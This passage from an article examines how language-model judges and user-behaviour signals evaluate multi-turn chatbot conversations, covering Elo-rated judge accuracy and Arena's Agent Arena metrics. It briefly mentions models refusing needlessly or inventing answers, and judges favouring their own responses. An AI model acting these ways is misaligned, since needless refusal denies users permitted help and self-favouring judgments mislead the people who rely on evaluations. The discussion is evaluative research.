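The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. With five-turn conversations, a random guess would succeed one time in 70. Because the conversations are written separately, the judge can't find the flaw just by looking for the one passage that differs.

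Tang and colleagues report results as Elo ratings, treating each attempt as a contest between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge gains points if it solves the pair, and the pair gains points if the judge fails. The Elo formula uses their ratings to give the judge's chance of solving the pair, which the table shows for six of the 21 judges. The pairs in the last two columns have the median rating for the hardest type of flaw and for the two easiest types.

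| Judge | Rating | Failing to ask about an ambiguous question (1525) | Inventing an answer or refusing needlessly (849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 74% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

These accuracies are estimated from the ratings, not measured directly. Tang and colleagues also left out pairs that all the judges got right or all got wrong, so a judge's accuracy on the full set could be higher or lower.

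Disorganised answers, with a median rating of 1475, were nearly as hard to identify as missing questions. Contradictions, evasive answers and forgotten instructions fell between these and the easiest flaws in difficulty. The best judges can evidently find most planted mistakes, but many models that write good replies are unreliable judges of whole conversations.

A missing question may be hard to identify partly because people would also disagree about whether the model should have asked one. In a manual check of 120 pairs, 17 were rejected as ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and 11 of those involved a missing question. The difficulty still matters for multi-turn tests, because a judge that can't recognise a missing question will tend to reward models that guess.

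Weaker judges often mislabeled other flaws as evasion. For the weakest judge, evasion's share of its answers was nearly 42 percentage points too high. A developer relying on such a judge might try to make a chat model more direct when its real problem was failing to ask questions. However, the ranking of the judges changed little when Tang and colleagues required them to identify only the right conversation and turn, not the type of flaw. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original.

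GPT-5.5 rates highly as a judge partly because it wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A more common concern is that judges favour their own replies. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer them.

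As with human raters, a judge's assessment also depends on whether it sees one conversation or two. On a sample of 100 pairs, Tang and colleagues had the judges grade each conversation separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversation over four points higher on average, while the three weakest judges scored it less than one point higher. The resulting ranking of judges correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from direct comparison, so a judge that is good at choosing between two conversations is not necessarily as good at grading one.

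Finding a planted flaw is easier than judging most real conversations. The judge knows from the question that there is one flaw to find, whereas two real conversations may each have several small faults. A judge who correctly finds A's almonds in turn three and B's dull shopping list in turn two still has to decide which matters more. Judging specific requirements avoids some of this difficulty, and Hy-MultiTurn's judges agreed on them 94% of the time.

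### Counting what users do

Users' behaviour can provide a score without a separate rater. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks, such as building a website, in which they can search the web, write files and run commands. The site assigns one model at random to each session and normally keeps it throughout, so the model has to live with its own earlier mistakes. Arena then looks for signs of success or failure, which it calls signals. The first ranking used five:

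- *Confirmed success:* whether the user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task was an approval.
- *Praise versus complaint:* whether the user's messages during a task contained more praise than complaints.
- *Steerability:* whether the user accepted the model's attempt to fix something after a correction.
- *Bash recovery:* how many attempts the model needed to get a working command after causing an error on the command line.
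- *Tool hallucination:* whether the model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average across all models. If three models complete 80%, 70% and 60% of their tasks, their scores are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena averages a model's scores across the signals to get its overall score. Because the site assigns models at random, a model can't score higher just by attracting users with easier tasks.

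The original steerability score had the same flaw as the last row of the dinner example. It counted only what happened after a correction, so a model that needed no corrections earned no credit. Suppose one model needs 20 corrections in 100 turns and fixes 18 of the mistakes immediately, while another needs two corrections in the same number of turns and fixes one. The first scores 90% and the second 50%, even though users corrected the second a tenth as often.

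Arena changed the rule on 30 September 2026, saying that the newest models needed fewer corrections but got no credit for it. The score now includes every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections lower it more than a mistake the model fixes immediately. If a model loses one point for a mistake it fixes immediately and two for one that needs further correction, the first model in the example loses 18 + 2 × 2 = 22 points per 100 turns and the second loses 1 + 2 = 3. These weights are invented too, but any similar rule would put the second model ahead.

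Bash recovery had a similar problem, because it ignored sessions without errors. It also counted any successful command after an error as a recovery, even if the command was unrelated to the error. In October, Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures the number of failures per command. The current overall score gives equal weight to this signal, task completion, praise versus complaint, and steerability. Arena's help page, updated on 18 November, still describes steerability as the share of corrections that lead to a satisfactory fix, which could mislead anyone interpreting the new scores.

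The revised score still counts only what users react to. If the user doesn't notice the almonds, model A gets full credit for turn three. If the user notices but leaves without saying so, there is no correction or complaint to count. Some corrections also aren't the model's fault, such as when a user asks for dinner for four and then remembers that ten people are coming.

Random assignment evens out differences between users at the start of a session, but the models then influence who gives feedback. If one model's mistakes make people leave without giving feedback while another's make them complain, the first may look better even though its users were less satisfied. Arena could check for this by comparing how many sessions with each model end without feedback, and by asking a random sample of users who stopped early whether they got what they needed.
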